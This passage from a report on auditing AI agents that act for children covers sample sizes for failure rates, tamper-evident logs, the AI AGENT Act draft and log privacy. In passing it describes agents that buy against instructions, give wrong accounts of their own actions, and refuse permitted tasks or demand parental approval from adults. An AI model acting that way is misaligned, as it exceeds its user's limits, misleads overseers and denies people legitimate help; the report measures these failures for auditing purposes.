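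The same rates also cover hand-offs. An agent that types a birth date itself counts as doing something forbidden, and an agent that won't prepare the form counts as refusing something permitted.

The auditor should report results for adult accounts separately, because an agent that treats everyone as a child could do well on every children's task while asking a 34-year-old for a parent's approval. For the same reason, the auditor should count the matched pairs in which the agent handles both the child's and the adult's account correctly.

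### How many tests are enough?

Suppose an agent passes 300 independent tests without doing anything forbidden. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 300 passes in a row is

(1 − *p*)^300

An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If an agent passes all 300, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this upper bound.

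| Tests with no failures | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These figures apply to each limit separately. If the auditor splits 300 tests evenly among six limits, passing all 50 tests for one limit still leaves a possible failure rate of almost 6% for that limit. One failure in 300 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and the auditor would need 473 tests with only one failure to bring it below 1%.

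The same calculation applies to the Institute's test of alerts. Even if all of its new accounts had been linked for long enough, getting no alerts from a dozen accounts would be consistent with a system that sends one up to about 22% of the time, which is still far too low to protect a child in danger.

Repeating one prompt 300 times doesn't give 300 independent tests. Suppose the auditor writes 30 scenarios and runs each ten times. If *ρ* measures how similar the results within a scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the tests are worth roughly

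300 / (1 + 9*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* at 0.5, that is about 55, so a perfect result only puts the failure rate below about 5%. New scenarios are worth more than new runs of old ones.

A company can also pass an audit by repeating it enough times. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of a perfect result in one audit of 300 tests, but about a 40% chance of at least one perfect result in ten such audits. The auditor should set the number of tests in advance and publish every attempt.

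Long tasks multiply small errors. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and the mistakes are independent, its chance of at least one mistake in 20 steps is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

To keep the error rate for the whole task below 1%, the error rate per step would have to be about 0.05%, and showing that would take almost 6,000 step tests without an error. It is easier to run 300 whole tasks and count each as a failure if anything goes wrong. Testing whole tasks also avoids assuming that errors at different steps are independent, which is doubtful here because an agent that mistakes a child for an adult at the first step will probably get the later steps wrong too.

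Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. If children made a million requests that an agent should refuse, it could carry out 10,000 of them. Software can compare every real payment with the approvals on record and list each payment that has no matching approval. For limits that depend on judgement, such as whether a seller is a business, the provider still has to estimate the failure rate from samples.

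### What a log has to show

That comparison works only if the provider keeps a log. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop has an order from the user's account, the AI company has the instruction not to buy, and the payment company has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction.

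The shop may have accepted the order because the user gave the agent access to the account weeks earlier. That access still works at the checkout, but only the AI company has the new instruction. Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that is sent with every request. The AI company would sign a record linking that number to the user's account, the agent and the task's limits, and the shop would check those limits before accepting an order.

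For a child's task, the log also has to cover age and the guardian's approval:

| Question | What the log should hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The account, the agent, the age band and its source | A teen's account, aged 13–15 by the birthday on file |
| What were the limits? | The task and the version of the rules in force | Find a used console, and don't pay without approval |
| Who approved? | The guardian's account, how they confirmed, and exactly what they saw | The mother, by fingerprint, $180 to this seller by 9 p.m. |
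| What did the agent do? | The result from the tool or payment company | $180 paid at 6:42 p.m., with a receipt number |

Ordinary software should write these entries because an agent's own account may be wrong, as sometimes happened in tests by Shahriar and colleagues. Each entry can include a code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone later changes an entry, the code in the next one will no longer match.

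The log should include refusals, or the auditor can't tell how often the agent turned down something harmless. The log also can't fully establish who agreed to a request, because it shows which account the request came from but not who was typing. When a child uses their mother's account, her confirmation by phone is the best evidence of who agreed.

### What the AI AGENT Act would require

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), a U.S. Senate bill, would regulate agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee, where it was still pending when Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it.

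The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a June discussion draft, would require an agent to keep real-time records of what it does for a user and show them to the user on request. NIST would identify or develop standards for auditable records. But the agent wouldn't have to show records that the user had told it to delete. This exception could defeat the purpose of the records when the user is a child, because a 14-year-old could have the agent buy a game and delete the record before a parent asked about it.

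The draft would also bar an agent from causing the user "reasonably foreseeable harm", and the user couldn't waive this duty by any form of consent. If giving a stranger a child's address counts as foreseeable harm, the company couldn't defend it by pointing out that the child pressed yes. The draft has no special rules for minors, though, apart from leaving COPPA in force.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill has two important gaps. It doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without permission. It also assumes that agents will reach platforms through a separate access channel, and doesn't address agents that operate a user's browser as if they were the user. Luitel adds that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved, so the shirt dispute could remain unresolved even if all three records were accurate.

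The draft would also let the FTC recognise independent bodies to certify agents, and a certified agent would be presumed to comply with its duties. No such body could get most of its revenue from a single agent provider or large platform. But a body funded entirely by fees from several AI companies would apparently qualify, and its tests could then protect those companies in a dispute.

### What logs cost a child

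A complete log of a teenager's tasks would show where they shop, whom they write to and what worries them. A parent could use it for surveillance, and a thief could use it to learn where the child lives. Even Luitel's reference number could reveal a child's activity across several shops, so he wants it to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

The provider can protect more of the child's privacy by recording actions instead of conversations. The log entry for the console purchase needs the price and the mother's approval, but not the hour of chat in which the child explained why they wanted it. If the agent sent someone a home address, the log can record that without including the address itself.

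To show later that a message was the one the mother approved, the provider can keep a code calculated from the text instead of the text itself. The code should depend on a secret key. Otherwise, anyone who stole the log could calculate the codes for every address in town and look for a match.

Different people should also see different parts of the log. The child can see everything, a parent sees the steps that needed approval, and an auditor sees a sample without names. Ersoz and colleagues also want parents to get a short summary whenever ChatGPT shows a child a safety warning. That may suit a 9-year-old, but it could stop a 16-year-old from asking about abuse at home. The log shouldn't record which child contacted a helpline. The provider can count successful hand-offs to helplines without linking them to anyone.

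How long the provider should keep an entry depends on which disputes it could help settle. The provider can delete the record of a price comparison within days. It should keep records of payments and approvals until the deadline for disputing the charge has passed, and neither the child nor the parent should be able to delete them sooner. A child's right to cancel a purchase can last beyond their eighteenth birthday, which is more than three years away for the 14-year-old who bought the console. The provider can give the family a signed receipt to keep for that long, then delete its own copy.
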